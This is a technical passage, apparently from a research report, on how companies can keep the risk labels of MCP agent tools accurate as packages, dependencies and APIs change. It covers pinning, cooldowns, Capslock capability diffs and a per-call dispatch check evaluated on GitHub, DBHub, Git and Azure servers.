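A *lockfile* lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. npm's lockfile also contains an integrity hash for each package from the registry, so the installer rejects a package whose content has changed. He et al. recommend that application developers store a lockfile with their code, and 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did so.

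However, an npm package does not pass its `package-lock.json` on to the people who install it. Even if a developer tests an MCP server with a lockfile, npm chooses the dependency versions again when a user starts the server with npx. A company can avoid this by creating a small project that depends on the server and storing that project's lockfile. It then installs the server with `npm ci`, which accepts only the versions in the lockfile, and points the client at the installed copy. This protection lasts until someone regenerates the lockfile, because npm then takes the newest versions that the ranges allow.

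A *container image* packages a program together with its runtime and operating system files. People usually request an image by a tag such as `latest`, which the publisher can move to another image. A *digest* is a hash that identifies one image, so a company that requests an image by digest always gets the same files. But if the image's start command is `npx -y postmark-mcp@latest`, the container downloads the latest server code each time it starts, even though the digest stays the same.

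A *source commit* identifies one state of a project's source code. Pinning to a commit works for a company that builds the server itself, as long as the commit includes a lockfile. It is unreliable for a package that somebody else built, because the package may contain different code. By Koi's account, an analyst who read Postmark's GitHub repository would have seen code without the BCC line and labelled `sendEmail` accordingly, while users ran a different program that they had installed from npm. An analyst should examine the package or image that will run and store its hash with the label.

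None of these pins fixes the behaviour of a remote service that the server calls.

### Dated versions of a web API

Some web API operators let developers pin a version. GitHub names each API version after its release date, and a program selects one by sending a header such as `X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10` with each request. According to GitHub's *API Versions*, breaking changes normally appear only in a new version, while additions reach all supported versions.

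| Change by GitHub | Does it reach programs that pin an older version? |
|---|---|
| Removes or renames a parameter | No |
| Removes a permitted value | No |
| Changes the permissions that a request needs | No |
| Adds an optional parameter | Yes |
| Adds a permitted value | Yes |
| Adds an operation | Yes |
| Fixes a critical security problem | Possibly, even if the fix breaks programs |

Pinning a version therefore doesn't block most widenings. If the storage provider behind `share_file` followed these rules, it could add `public` to the version the company had pinned. GitHub's *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (2026) says the new version was the first dated version with breaking changes, so a program pinned to the November 2022 version had been receiving additions for more than three years.

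Pinning the handler's code as well removes much of this risk, unless the handler forwards whatever the model writes. GitHub's examples of breaking and additive changes don't include new defaults for optional parameters, so a developer can't tell from them whether a pinned version would keep an old default.

GitHub supports a version for at least 24 months after its successor appears. For the 2022 version, support ends on 10 March 2028. What happens then depends on whether the program names a version:

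- If its requests name the 2022 version, GitHub rejects them with the error "410 Gone". The tool stops working until somebody updates it.
- If its requests name no version, GitHub currently treats them as requests for the 2022 version. After retirement, it will apply the next oldest version that it still supports.

The error is inconvenient, but it doesn't make the label understate the tool's risk, because a rejected request has no effect. In the other case, the tool may behave differently on the day of the switch even though its operator has changed nothing. Before GitHub retires a version, it adds headers with the planned dates to its responses. A company could use these headers as a *re-analysis trigger*, an event that causes someone to infer the label again.

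According to Stripe's *Versioning*, a request to the payment company's API that specifies no version uses the account's default, which the account's owner can change on a web page. Changing that default could alter the behaviour of every tool that relies on it. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* therefore recommends setting the version in code. Recent releases of Stripe's client libraries do this automatically, each using the API version that was current when Stripe released it. With these releases, a lockfile that pins the library also pins the API version, but an ordinary library update may change it.

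A client may be unable to pin a hosted MCP server, because it can't request a particular release of the handler. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a study of threats to the protocol, points out that MCP has no version pinning for tool descriptions either. An operator could offer a separate address for each version, but users would have to trust that the code behind each address stays the same. A company that needs a firm pin has to run its own copy of the server, which it can do only if the operator publishes the software.

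### Late security fixes

Pinning blocks useful updates as well as harmful ones. A company that had pinned DBHub 0.22.2 would have kept a version whose read-only mode could alter a database. In a simulation by He and colleagues, pinning direct dependencies raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, about 27%. The simulation assumed that developers never updated pinned versions by hand, so the increase would be smaller for a team that updates them.

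Many teams do update, but late. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in Java libraries, whose users commonly pin exact versions. About 82% of the vulnerabilities had a fixed release before the US National Vulnerability Database published them, so projects could have updated before most attackers knew about them. Yet 85.3% of the 1,677 observed updates to a fixed release came after publication.

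Automation seems to help projects adopt fixes much sooner. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, has a feature that regularly proposes new versions of a project's dependencies. Projects with this feature on adopted the repaired release after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Teams that turn it on may also be more careful in other ways, so the feature may not account for the whole difference. Only 8.5% of the observed updates came from projects that had it on at the time.

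The typical delay may be longer than these medians. Hasan and colleagues found 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library, and observed an update in fewer than 4% of them.

Pinning is therefore safe only if someone regularly updates the pinned versions. Leaving all versions unpinned would bring in fixes sooner, but it would also have installed the altered postmark-mcp at the next restart.

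### Waiting before an update

A common compromise is a *cooldown*, a rule against installing a new release until it has been public for some days, which gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks left attackers a window of less than a week.

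The same wait would have worked less well against postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September, so a one-day wait would have ended on the 18th, a three-day wait on the 20th and a seven-day wait on the 24th. The package was gone from npm by the 25th. Even after a seven-day wait, users could have installed the altered version for up to a day, and it would have kept running on their machines after the package left npm.

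Several of Santos-Grueiro's cases involve very popular packages such as axios, where many people notice a strange release and the real maintainer objects to it. A small MCP server has fewer observers, and the publisher of postmark-mcp was the attacker, so there was no separate maintainer to object. Companies should probably wait longer before installing updates to little-known servers than to popular libraries, and rely less on the wait to protect them.

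Another objection is that a cooldown shifts the risk to others. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait benefit from those who install a release first and suffer the attack. If everyone waited, there would be fewer victims to raise the alarm. But security companies also scan new releases, and their scanners would still work if all users waited. Koi, for example, says its automated system flagged version 1.0.16.

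Cooldowns are becoming more common. By the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set one in Dependabot, most often for seven days (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). GitHub later made three days the default for routine updates and left security updates immediate.

Dependabot's cooldown covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A launch command ending in `@latest` doesn't go through Dependabot, so it needs a cooldown in the package manager. npm added a setting for this in February 2026. Another package manager, pnpm, has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro notes that it installs a newer release anyway if no suitable version is old enough. pnpm enforces the wait strictly only when the user sets it explicitly.

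Security fixes need an exemption from the cooldown, which will otherwise add to the delays that Hasan and colleagues measured. The exemption should require an entry in a vulnerability database, because the publisher of a malicious release can call it a security fix.

Automatic rules about a release's origin can't replace this judgement. An optional pnpm policy refuses any release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found that the policy would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a genuine security fix for the library semver by hand.

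Waiting to adopt a release gives others time to find an attack, but it doesn't show whether a legitimate update makes a label false. The company still has to compare the new release with the one it labelled before moving the pin. Security fixes can skip the wait but still need this review. The postmark-mcp update had one notable line for a reviewer to read, and it contained an unfamiliar email address. But a lockfile update can replace dozens of packages at once, which is far more code than a person can read each time.

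## Capslock and other tools that re-analyse code on each update

A program can search an update for the code that affects the outside world, so a person has to read only that part. Google released one such program, Capslock, in August 2023 for packages written in Go. It lists a package's *capabilities*, the privileged operations that the package and its dependencies can perform, such as connecting to a network or running another program. Google's announcement, *Capslock* (2023), suggests using it to look for unexpected capabilities whenever a package or its dependencies change.

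### How Capslock infers capabilities

Go programs normally open files and network connections through functions in Go's standard library. Capslock looks for ways to reach those functions:

1. It loads the source code of the package and its dependencies.
2. It builds a *call graph*, a map of which functions may call which others.
3. It looks up the standard-library functions in a table that assigns capabilities to them.
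4. It gives each function in the package the capabilities of every standard-library function it can reach, however many calls away, and records an example path for each.

According to Google, the table labels whole packages first and then makes exceptions for single functions. For example, everything in the `os` package counts as "operating system" by default, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, counts as "files".

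Google's *Examples* applies the method to code from an attempted attack in August 2022, in which someone cloned thousands of GitHub repositories and added a short function to them. The function sent the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords, to a server and ran whatever command came back. Capslock lists eight capabilities for the function, including network access and execution. A reviewer who read the function would recognise the attack at once, but might never reach it among thousands of lines of code.

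Capslock handles only Go. *What's in a Package?* (2024) follows call paths in Java packages in much the same way.

### An indirect dependency that gains network access

Suppose a company runs a local MCP server, written in Go, with a tool called `convert_note` that reads a note and returns it as a web page. The tool's handler uses a library called `markdown`, which uses a package called `links` to check that web addresses are well formed. An analyst has labelled the tool "read-only, sends nothing outside". Version 1.5 of `links` then starts visiting each address to see whether the page exists.

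The analyst saved a report before the update and now runs Capslock again in its comparison mode, which Google's *Using Capslock* describes:

```
capslock -packages=./notes -output=json > old.json
# update the dependency
capslock -packages=./notes -output=compare old.json
```

| Capability of the handler | With `links` 1.4 | With `links` 1.5 | Example path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Yes | Yes | `Convert` → `os.ReadFile` |
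| Network | No | Yes | `Convert` → `markdown.Render` → `links.Check` → `http.Get` |

The label is now false because converting a private note contacts every site the note mentions. A hash of the tool's definition would not reveal this, but the path in Capslock's report shows the analyst which package to read.

The company should compare capabilities for each handler, not for the whole server. If one tool on a server already uploads notes, the server-wide list already includes network access and won't change when another tool gains it. Capslock's JSON report allows the comparison by handler because it has an entry for each function. It also records the version of each dependency, which the company can store with the label.

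Maintainers can check a change before they release it. Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) documents a command that lists the capabilities added between two states of a Git repository.

### False alarms and missed capabilities

Capslock treats every branch of a function as code that may run. If `links` visited addresses only when an option was on, and the `convert_note` handler never turned it on, Capslock would still report network access. A label saying the tool does not access the network would be true, but the analyst would have to read the code to find that out.

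Such reports can be common even for harmless libraries. The deps.dev page for *golang.org/x/text*, Go's text-processing library, shows Capslock's results for one version, including 56 direct and 45 indirect entries for network access. Most tools that use the library to handle text never access the network through it. The entries probably come from programs in the same module that download language data.

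Capslock cannot follow some code. Google's *Caveats* lists reflection, in which a program chooses a function while it is running, code in C or assembly, and other programs that a package starts. Capslock usually reports each of these as its own capability, such as "execution" for a package that starts other programs. This is a reasonable warning in a first review, but it makes later comparisons less useful, because a package that already has "execution" can switch from starting a harmless program to starting a harmful one without gaining a capability in the report.

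Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025), in *GoLeash*, measured how often Capslock detects malicious additions. They inserted data-stealing code into five large Go programs, including the server-management system Kubernetes, one package at a time. They counted an insertion as detected if it needed a capability that Capslock had not already found in that package.

| | Packages that ran in the tests | Capslock detected | GoLeash detected |
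|---|---|---|---|
| In Capslock's call graph | 288 | 176 (61%) | 284 (99%) |
| Missing from the call graph | 365 | 0 | 364 (more than 99%) |

GoLeash, the researchers' own tool, watches the requests that a running program makes to the operating system and works out which package made each one. Capslock did worse partly because it uses broad categories, such as one that covers both reading and writing files. The packages missing from its call graph were typically ones the program reached through reflection or plug-ins.

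But GoLeash can check only code that runs. Capslock also analysed 1,056 packages that the tests never used, and detected the insertion in 725 of them (69%). A company could therefore use Capslock to check rarely used code and a monitor to watch what the server does when it runs.

An empty report may mean that the analysis failed. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a static analyser, which reads code without running it, on a set of vulnerable servers. The analyser detected nothing in the seven JavaScript servers, one of which ran arbitrary code. The researchers also ran the servers in an isolated environment and flagged all seven as high-risk. *Crustify* (2026) describes a similar problem with Cargo Scan, an analyser for Rust. If a package's settings file doesn't state its version number literally, Cargo Scan reports no effects and exits as if it had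 succeeded. An automated system should confirm that the analyser read the code before it accepts a result of "no capabilities".

### Review effort in Rust and npm

*Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) describes Cargo Scan, a tool that finds potentially dangerous operations in Rust code, such as file access, network access and unsafe use of memory. A reviewer then marks each one as safe, unsafe or "caller-checked". The last mark is for code whose safety depends on how other code uses it. For example, a function that reads any file it is given may be harmless when it reads a settings file and harmful when it reads a private key. Cargo Scan stores the marks in an audit file and directs the reviewer to the places that call each caller-checked function.

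Zoghbi and colleagues analysed the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages, each without its dependencies, and found no such operations in 3,434 of them. They also reviewed hyper, a popular library for web connections, with all its optional features. Hyper and its dependencies total 30 packages and about 160,000 lines of code, and Cargo Scan presented 17 of the packages for review. The reviewers had to read a mean of 13.1% of the lines in each package and a median of 0.4%, so most of the work was in a few packages.

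Reviewers can also skip dependency functions that the main package never reaches. For seven of the packages, this reduced the code to review from 4,292 lines to 3,145. Cargo Scan can't yet limit a review to the differences between two versions, which would help most when packages update often.

Two studies replayed past npm updates to find how often a package needed more capabilities than before. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used four broad permissions. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (Ohm, Pohl and Boes, 2023) treated each built-in module and global object in Node.js, the program that runs most npm packages, as a capability. It also tried a finer version that counts the individual functions within them.

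| Study | Unit of comparison | Updates that needed something new |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Network, files, processes, or everything | 0.5% of 5,042 updates |
| Ohm and colleagues, coarse | Each module or global object | 14.7% of patch, 40.2% of minor and 62.5% of major updates |
| Ohm and colleagues, fine | Each function or property within them | 20.4% of patch, 49.6% of minor and 65.9% of major updates |

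The studies' results differ largely because they count different things. Many of the new capabilities in the study by Ohm and colleagues were global objects such as `Buffer`, which handles raw data and has no outside effect by itself. The figure from Ferreira and colleagues is low partly because a third of the updates were to packages that already had every permission and could not gain more. Without those updates, the rate is about 0.8%.

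These are the closest published figures to *h*, the share of changes that add an effect the label doesn't allow. They differ from *h* because a package can gain file access without making a label false, or start misusing access it already had.

Ferreira and colleagues blocked all three known attacks that they replayed, and Ohm and colleagues blocked nine of ten. The finer comparison raised more alarms but blocked no additional attacks, because the packages had not used the necessary modules at all before the attacks. Detectors that look for unusual updates can also raise many alarms. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) cites an earlier system that flagged 539 of 2,288 updates (24%) as suspicious.

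The analysis takes little computer time by comparison. Ohm and colleagues' program inferred the coarse capabilities of a package and its dependencies in a median of half a second, and 90% of packages took less than 7.3 seconds.

### Analysing only the functions that an update affects

An analyser can avoid repeating work by storing a *summary* of each function, a short record of what a call to it can do. For capabilities, the summary of a function *f* is

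*S(f) = D(f) ∪ S(g<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ S(g<sub>n</sub>)*,

where *D(f)* is the set of capabilities that *f* uses directly and *g<sub>1</sub>* to *g<sub>n</sub>* are the functions it calls. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (2023) uses summaries to analyse programs together with their dependencies, which can number in the hundreds.

After an update, an incremental analyser recomputes the summaries of the functions whose code has changed. If a function's summary is different, the analyser also recomputes the summaries of the functions that call it, and continues up each chain of callers until a new summary matches the stored one.

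When `links.Check` starts to visit web addresses, its summary gains "network". The analyser then recomputes the summaries of `markdown.Render` and `Convert`, which also gain "network". It keeps the stored summaries of all functions that can't reach `links.Check`. If the update had only made `links.Check` faster, its summary would have stayed the same and the analyser would have stopped there.

The analyser also has to update the call graph. In Go, a call can refer to an *interface*, a set of operations that several types of object may provide. If an update adds a new type, the same line of code may reach a different function. An analyser that looked only for changed functions would miss this. If functions call each other in a cycle, the analyser also has to repeat the calculation until no summary changes.

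Reusing summaries mainly helps with slower kinds of analysis, since a full capability analysis often takes seconds. A person or a language model might need minutes to judge what each function does, and a company could reuse those judgements for code that hasn't changed. But the summaries must be detailed enough. If a summary contains only "network", it will stay the same when a change uses an existing connection for a new purpose, and the analyser will stop there.

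### An email tool with a hidden recipient

Suppose a `send_email` tool has the label "irreversible, sends the message only to the address in `to`", and an update then adds a hidden blind copy, as happened with postmark-mcp. Suppose also that the server is written in Go, so Capslock can analyse it.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Network | Network |
| Call path | `SendEmail` → `client.Send` → `http.Post` | The same |
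| Recipients | The address in `to` | The address in `to` and a fixed outside address |

The label is now false, but Capslock's comparison shows no change because the tool needed network access from the start and the new release uses it through the same functions.

The experiments by Cesarano and colleagues show the same weakness on a larger scale. A policy that listed the capabilities of each whole program detected none of the 653 data-stealing insertions, because every program already used the necessary capabilities somewhere. Separate policies for each package detected nearly all of them. But Cesarano and colleagues warn that malicious code can escape even these policies if it does only what its package is already allowed to do, for example by sending data over the package's usual connections. The hidden blind copy sends data this way.

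To detect it, an analyser has to follow the data as well as the calls. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) does this for MCP tools that handle files. Its system identifies which tool argument reaches a file operation, infers which files the tool should be able to access, and runs the tool to check whether it can access any others. A similar analysis for email would establish that only the value of `to` can reach the recipient list. In the new release, a fixed address also reaches it, so the analysis would raise an alarm.

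An analyst could also run a differential test by sending the same message through the old and new releases to a fake email service. The message would have one recipient under the old release and two under the new one. This is easier to set up than data-flow analysis, but a malicious release could avoid detection by adding the second recipient only to some messages, or only after a certain date.

### Events that should trigger a new analysis

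A company can store the state of each input with the label and infer the label again when an input changes. The table lists the main triggers for re-analysis.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New artifact digest | The server's package or container image | Compare each handler's capabilities and data flows with the labelled release |
| New lockfile | Direct or indirect dependencies | Analyse the new versions and the handlers that can reach them |
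| New definition hash | Arguments, defaults, hints or descriptions | Look for wider inputs, new defaults and hidden instructions |
| New endpoint host | The operator, the code and the credentials | Treat the tool as new until someone establishes who runs the host |
| New configuration or credentials | Active options and what the server can access | Recheck the effects that depend on them |
| Retirement of an API version | How the provider handles the same request | Test the next version before the switch |
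| Analyser update | Nothing in the tool, but the analysis may find more | Run the new analyser on the release in use |
| Observed mismatch | Unknown | Apply the strictest label at once, then find the cause |
| Expiry date | Anything the other triggers missed | Repeat the analysis or the test calls |

With a local server, the company can keep the old release running until analysis of the new one finishes. A hosted server may already be running the new code when the trigger occurs, so the client should apply a stricter label until the analysis is done.

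The digest trigger misses servers that load their main code from an outside host while running. Shen and colleagues list such loading as a threat. A company could block these downloads or also check the hash of each downloaded file.

A new version of an analyser may assign capabilities differently. Google warns that Capslock's capability names and mappings may change until version 1.0, and MacPorts' *capslock* listing still gave the version as 0.3.2 in August 2026. If an analyst compares reports from different versions of Capslock, some of the differences may come from Capslock itself. Running the same version on both releases of the analysed code avoids this.

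An observed mismatch is any evidence that a tool did something its label excludes. For example, a network log might show that `convert_note` contacted an outside host. The label is already wrong in that case, so the client should switch to a stricter one before anyone investigates.

### Expiry and test calls for remote services

None of these analysers works on a remote service whose operator keeps the code private, such as the storage provider behind `share_file`. The company can limit the damage from unseen changes by giving the tool's label an expiry date. After that date, the client treats `share_file` as irreversible and asks for approval each time, until someone confirms or replaces the label.

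Narrow labels need earlier expiry dates than broad ones, and the strictest label needs none.

The company can also repeat a fixed set of test calls and check their effects. For `share_file`, a test could work as follows:

1. Create a test team with one employee and one guest from another company.
2. Use the tool to share a harmless file with the team.
3. Try to open the file as the employee, as the guest and as a stranger.
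4. Withdraw the share and check that the file's original access list is back.
5. Compare the results with those from the day the analyst wrote the label.

If the provider has started including guests in teams, the guest can now open the file and the test fails. The tool's reply to the client may look unchanged, so the test has to check who can open the file.

Test calls reveal only the effects that someone thought to check. A provider may also introduce a change to some accounts before others, and a malicious operator could recognise the test account and treat it differently. To test irreversible actions such as sending email, the company needs recipients it controls.

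### How long a label stays wrong between checks

With periodic checks, a tool can change the day after a check, leaving its label wrong until the next one. The average time a label is wrong can be calculated from *λ*, the average number of label-breaking changes per month, and *T*, the number of months between checks. This calculation assumes that the changes arrive independently at a constant rate, that none cancels another out, and that every check finds and corrects a stale label.

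The label is valid right after a check. The probability that no label-breaking change arrives in the next *t* months is *e<sup>−λt</sup>*, so the probability that the label is stale by then is *1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>*. Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the label is stale:

*(1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>) dt = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)/(λT)*.

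The table uses *λ* = 0.1, or one label-breaking change every ten months. This rate is only an illustration.

| Time between checks | Share of time the label is stale |
|---|---|
| One week | 1.1% |
| One month | 4.8% |
| Three months | 13.6% |
| One year | 41.8% |

When *λT* is small, the share is close to *λT*/2, so checking twice as often or halving *λ* roughly halves it. If 12% of tools change in a month and a quarter of those changes break a label, *λ* is about 0.03 per month, and the share is 1.5% with monthly checks and 4.4% with quarterly ones. Changes tend to come in clusters, as Bharti found in the MCP registry, so a formula based on the average rate probably overestimates the share.

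The assumption that every check succeeds matters more. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and each monthly check has only a 50% chance of finding a stale label. A stale label then stays stale for an extra month on average, and the share of time a label is stale rises from 4.8% to about 13.1%, which is almost as bad as checking perfectly once a quarter. More frequent checks would not help with a tool like `send_email`, where a capability comparison would miss the hidden recipient every time.

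## Formation-consistent dispatch: checking a pending call against a new release

Even if a company re-analyses every update, some calls that colleagues approved under the old release may still be waiting to run. A new label for the tool covers future calls, but it doesn't determine whether an already approved call may run on code that the approver never considered. In September 2026, Kim and Kang proposed *formation-consistent dispatch* to address this. "Formation" is when the model writes a call, and "dispatch" is the step that sends the call to the code that will run it.

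Under this scheme, a call normally runs only on the release whose definition the model read. If the operator has retired that release, the call may run on one other release, the successor. The system must have recorded the successor when the model wrote the call, and must have predicted from the successor's source code that the call would stay within what the user approved. Otherwise, the model has to write a new call and the user has to give any approval again.

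### Actual, predicted and approved effects

The prediction comes from an *effect profile*, a reviewed description of one tool's handler. The profile's author specifies which code structure it can interpret, which arguments it supports, which effects it models, what it assumes about the environment, and when it must give no prediction. A program uses the profile to extract facts from each release's source code and turn them into rules that predict a call's effects.

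The approval is an *effect contract*, a list of limits for one call. It specifies the account, the operation, the permitted destinations and resources, how widely visible the result may be, whether the call may change anything, and where it may write. Trusted client-side software builds the contract from the definition the model read, the call's arguments, the user's account and any separate approval.

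For a call *c* and a release *r*, let *E(r, c)* be the actual effects of the kinds the profile covers, *P(r, c)* the predicted effects, and *A(c)* the approved effects. The call may run on *r* only if

*E(r, c) ⊆ P(r, c) ⊆ A(c)*.

A program checks the second inclusion, *P ⊆ A*, for each call. The first, *E ⊆ P*, depends on trusting the people who wrote and reviewed the profile. If a profile predicts effects that can't happen, the system refuses some harmless calls. If it leaves out an effect that can happen, the system may let a harmful call through, and checking *P ⊆ A* won't reveal the mistake.

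### From source code to a verdict

GitHub's change to `create_repository` came down to one line in the handler:

```go
// Old release: a missing value becomes false
private, err := OptionalParam[bool](args, "private")

// New release: a missing value becomes true
private, err := OptionalBoolParamWithDefault(args, "private", true)
```

Suppose a model reads the definition from version 1.4.0 and writes a call that contains only the name `project-x`. The operator then plans to go back to 1.3.0. The system decides whether the call may run there as follows:

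1. The client's software builds the contract. The call may create `project-x` in the user's GitHub account, and the repository may be no more visible than "private", because the definition gave that as the default.
2. The profile's program finds the `CreateRepository` handler and the line that reads `private`. It confirms that the value passes unchanged into the request to GitHub's API.
3. It records one fact about each release, the default for a missing value. This is `true` in 1.4.0 and `false` in 1.3.0.
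4. It turns the fact into a rule: use the value in the call if there is one, and otherwise use the default. `true` means a private repository, and `false` means a public one.
5. The verifier applies the 1.3.0 rule to the call. The predicted effect is a public repository, which the contract doesn't allow, so it refuses to let the call run on 1.3.0.

If the call had included `private: true`, step 5 would have predicted a private repository and allowed the call. The table shows the results for the same contract, which permits only a private repository.

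| Call | Prediction for 1.4.0 | Allowed on 1.4.0? | Prediction for 1.3.0 | Allowed on 1.3.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Private | Yes | Public | No |
| `private: true` | Private | Yes | Private | Yes |
| `private: false` | Public | No | Public | No |

A capability comparison could not distinguish the two releases, because both create repositories by sending a request over the network. GitHub's own tests would not have helped either, because the same commit that changed the default also changed the test for a name-only call to expect a private repository instead of a public one. The developers made the change deliberately, to keep agents from accidentally publishing source code, configuration and commit history (SamMorrowDrums, 2026, *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*).

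The profile traces the value only as far as the outgoing request. It assumes a specific client library, account, organisation, API address and set of intermediate programs, which the operator must register along with the release. If GitHub changed how its service processed the same request, the prediction could be wrong even though the handler's code had not changed.

### What reviewers have to get right

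Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, one for each product whose changes they had studied. Each profile covers a single handler and a limited set of calls.

| Handler | What the profile predicts | Example of a call without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `git_diff` in the reference Git server | Whether the call writes a file | An unfamiliar Git option on a release without the security fix |
| DBHub's query tool | Whether a query changes the database | Several database statements at once |
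| GitHub's `create_repository` | Whether the repository is public | A repository name outside the contract |
| Azure's tool for creating a Redis store | Whether the store is open to the public internet | An explicit network setting on a release that ignores it |

For the older Azure release, the profile returns "unknown" even if the call explicitly turns public access off, and the system treats "unknown" as a refusal.

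Each profile includes an inventory of the functions that the handler may call, to reduce the chance that a new release does something the profile doesn't model. If a release calls any other function in the reviewed part of the code, the system won't use its rules until somebody has reviewed it. Kim and Kang tested this by adding a file operation, a network operation and the launch of another program to one release of each product. The check rejected all 12 additions and accepted four control versions in which they had added only comments.

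The inventory lists function names but not how the code uses those functions, so it could miss a hidden blind copy, as a capability comparison could. To catch one, a profile for an email tool would also have to trace every address that can end up on the message.

Seven further tests covered misleading edits to the Git and DBHub handlers. In one, the researchers moved the Git server's check for dangerous options to after the command runs, and the profile still correctly classified the release as dangerous. In another, they put text resembling a safety check into a comment, and the profile ignored it. These tests show that the profiles do more than search for keywords, but the same team designed both the edits and the profiles.

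A second process also repeats the extraction for each release and must produce the same rules. This can expose a corrupted or altered record, but if the profile is wrong, both processes will make the same mistake.

Checking input schemas requires even more trust in the server at this point. Ameur and colleagues' proof covers a call's arguments, and they extend it to the call's effects only by assuming "fidelity", meaning that the server never does more than the arguments permit. An effect profile replaces part of that assumption with evidence from the source code.

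### Why a call has only one possible successor

An MCP call has no standard field for the release it was written for, but it can carry extra metadata. Kim and Kang use this metadata for a signed credential that identifies the tool, its definition, and the exact software and configuration behind it. The client software stores the credential with the definitions the model read and attaches it to the call. A gateway checks the credential, removes it, and sends the original call to the matching release. The credential never reaches the model or the handler, so neither needs to change.

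The client's record may also name one successor version, with a certificate that the call's predicted effects under that version fit the contract. Nobody can add a successor to the record later. Suppose the model writes a call for version 1, and the record names version 2 as the successor. If the system then certifies version 3, the call still can't run on version 3.

Kim and Kang argue that an approval can depend on more than the listed effects, so the rule should hold even if someone later certifies that another program's effects are harmless. A security team may have approved a particular program because of who built it, how it is configured or which credentials it holds. Another program might create the same private repository but give different people access to the user's token. With a fixed successor, the operator can later stop a waiting call but can't send it to a program outside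 the original approval.

They tested the rule with versions 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 of GitHub's server, which had identical definitions. When the record included 1.5.0 and its certificate from the start, the call ran on 1.5.0 in all three trials after 1.4.0 was retired. When the same certificate arrived later, the waiting call never ran, although a newly written call did in all three trials. The timing rule caused the refusals, since the certificate was valid and the effect was acceptable.

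The prototype allows only one successor, but the same approach would work with an ordered list if the system fixed the list's members and their order when the model wrote the call.

The scheme lets a call use its successor only after the old release has stopped accepting calls and the system has accounted for all its unfinished ones. If the gateway loses the connection after sending a call to the old release, the repository may or may not exist, and sending the call to the successor could repeat the action. Kim and Kang also tried a simpler rule that used the successor whenever the old release was unreachable. In all 20 trials, that rule ran the successor while the old release still had a call in progress, whereas formation-consistent dispatch refused the call each time.

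A last check runs just before the call takes effect, because traffic may reach a program other than the one the gateway chose. When the researchers replaced the registered software with another copy, this check stopped the call before the handler ran.

### Results on 32 releases

Kim and Kang applied the profiles to eight official releases of each product. For 29 of the 32 releases, the profile produced rules without edits. The other three were DBHub releases, starting with version 0.24.0, in which developers had moved the query-classification code into different modules. The profile no longer matched the code's structure, so the system escalated these releases to a human reviewer.

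| Product | Releases before the change in behaviour | Releases after it | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Git server | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DBHub | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GitHub's server | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Azure MCP Server | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For the Git server and DBHub, the researchers compared the rules with the real handlers' behavior, and the two matched for all 13 releases that had rules. For GitHub and Azure, they ran a holdout test on releases not used to build the profiles. They built each profile from two releases, froze it, and then chose 16 other releases from their tags and commit data before looking at the code. All 16 produced rules without changes to the profiles.

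The researchers checked the holdout rules against a separate program that also read the source code. This is weaker evidence than running every release, because both programs could misinterpret the same code. They also ran one release from each of the four products through the complete system, with local programs standing in for GitHub and Azure. In each case, the system ran the safe call and stopped the dangerous one.

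The 29 successes required the profiles to recognise only eight distinct behaviours, because the relevant facts stayed the same within each group of releases in the table. Kim and Kang chose the releases because they lay on either side of known changes, and they limit the result to reuse across those changes, so it doesn't show how often a profile would keep working through ordinary updates. Three of DBHub's eight releases needed a reviewer, which may be closer to what a company should expect from a project that reorganises its code.

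They added the function inventory after the holdout test. When they reran all 32 releases with it, the same 29 produced rules and the same three needed review, so the extra check caused no new escalations in this sample.

### Six approved calls after a rollback

Another experiment tested whether checking each call works better than making one decision for the whole release. Kim and Kang used two calls, both written and approved under GitHub's version 1.4.0. One set `private: true`, and the other gave only a name. They then retired 1.4.0, leaving 1.3.0 as the possible successor, and repeated each call three times under four policies.

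| Policy | Calls with `private: true` that ran | Name-only calls that ran | Calls needing new approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning: use only the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Deny every call on the new release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Approve every call on the new release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

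Approving the release as a whole let through all three unwanted public repositories. Formation-consistent dispatch prevented them and kept the approvals for the three calls that were still safe.

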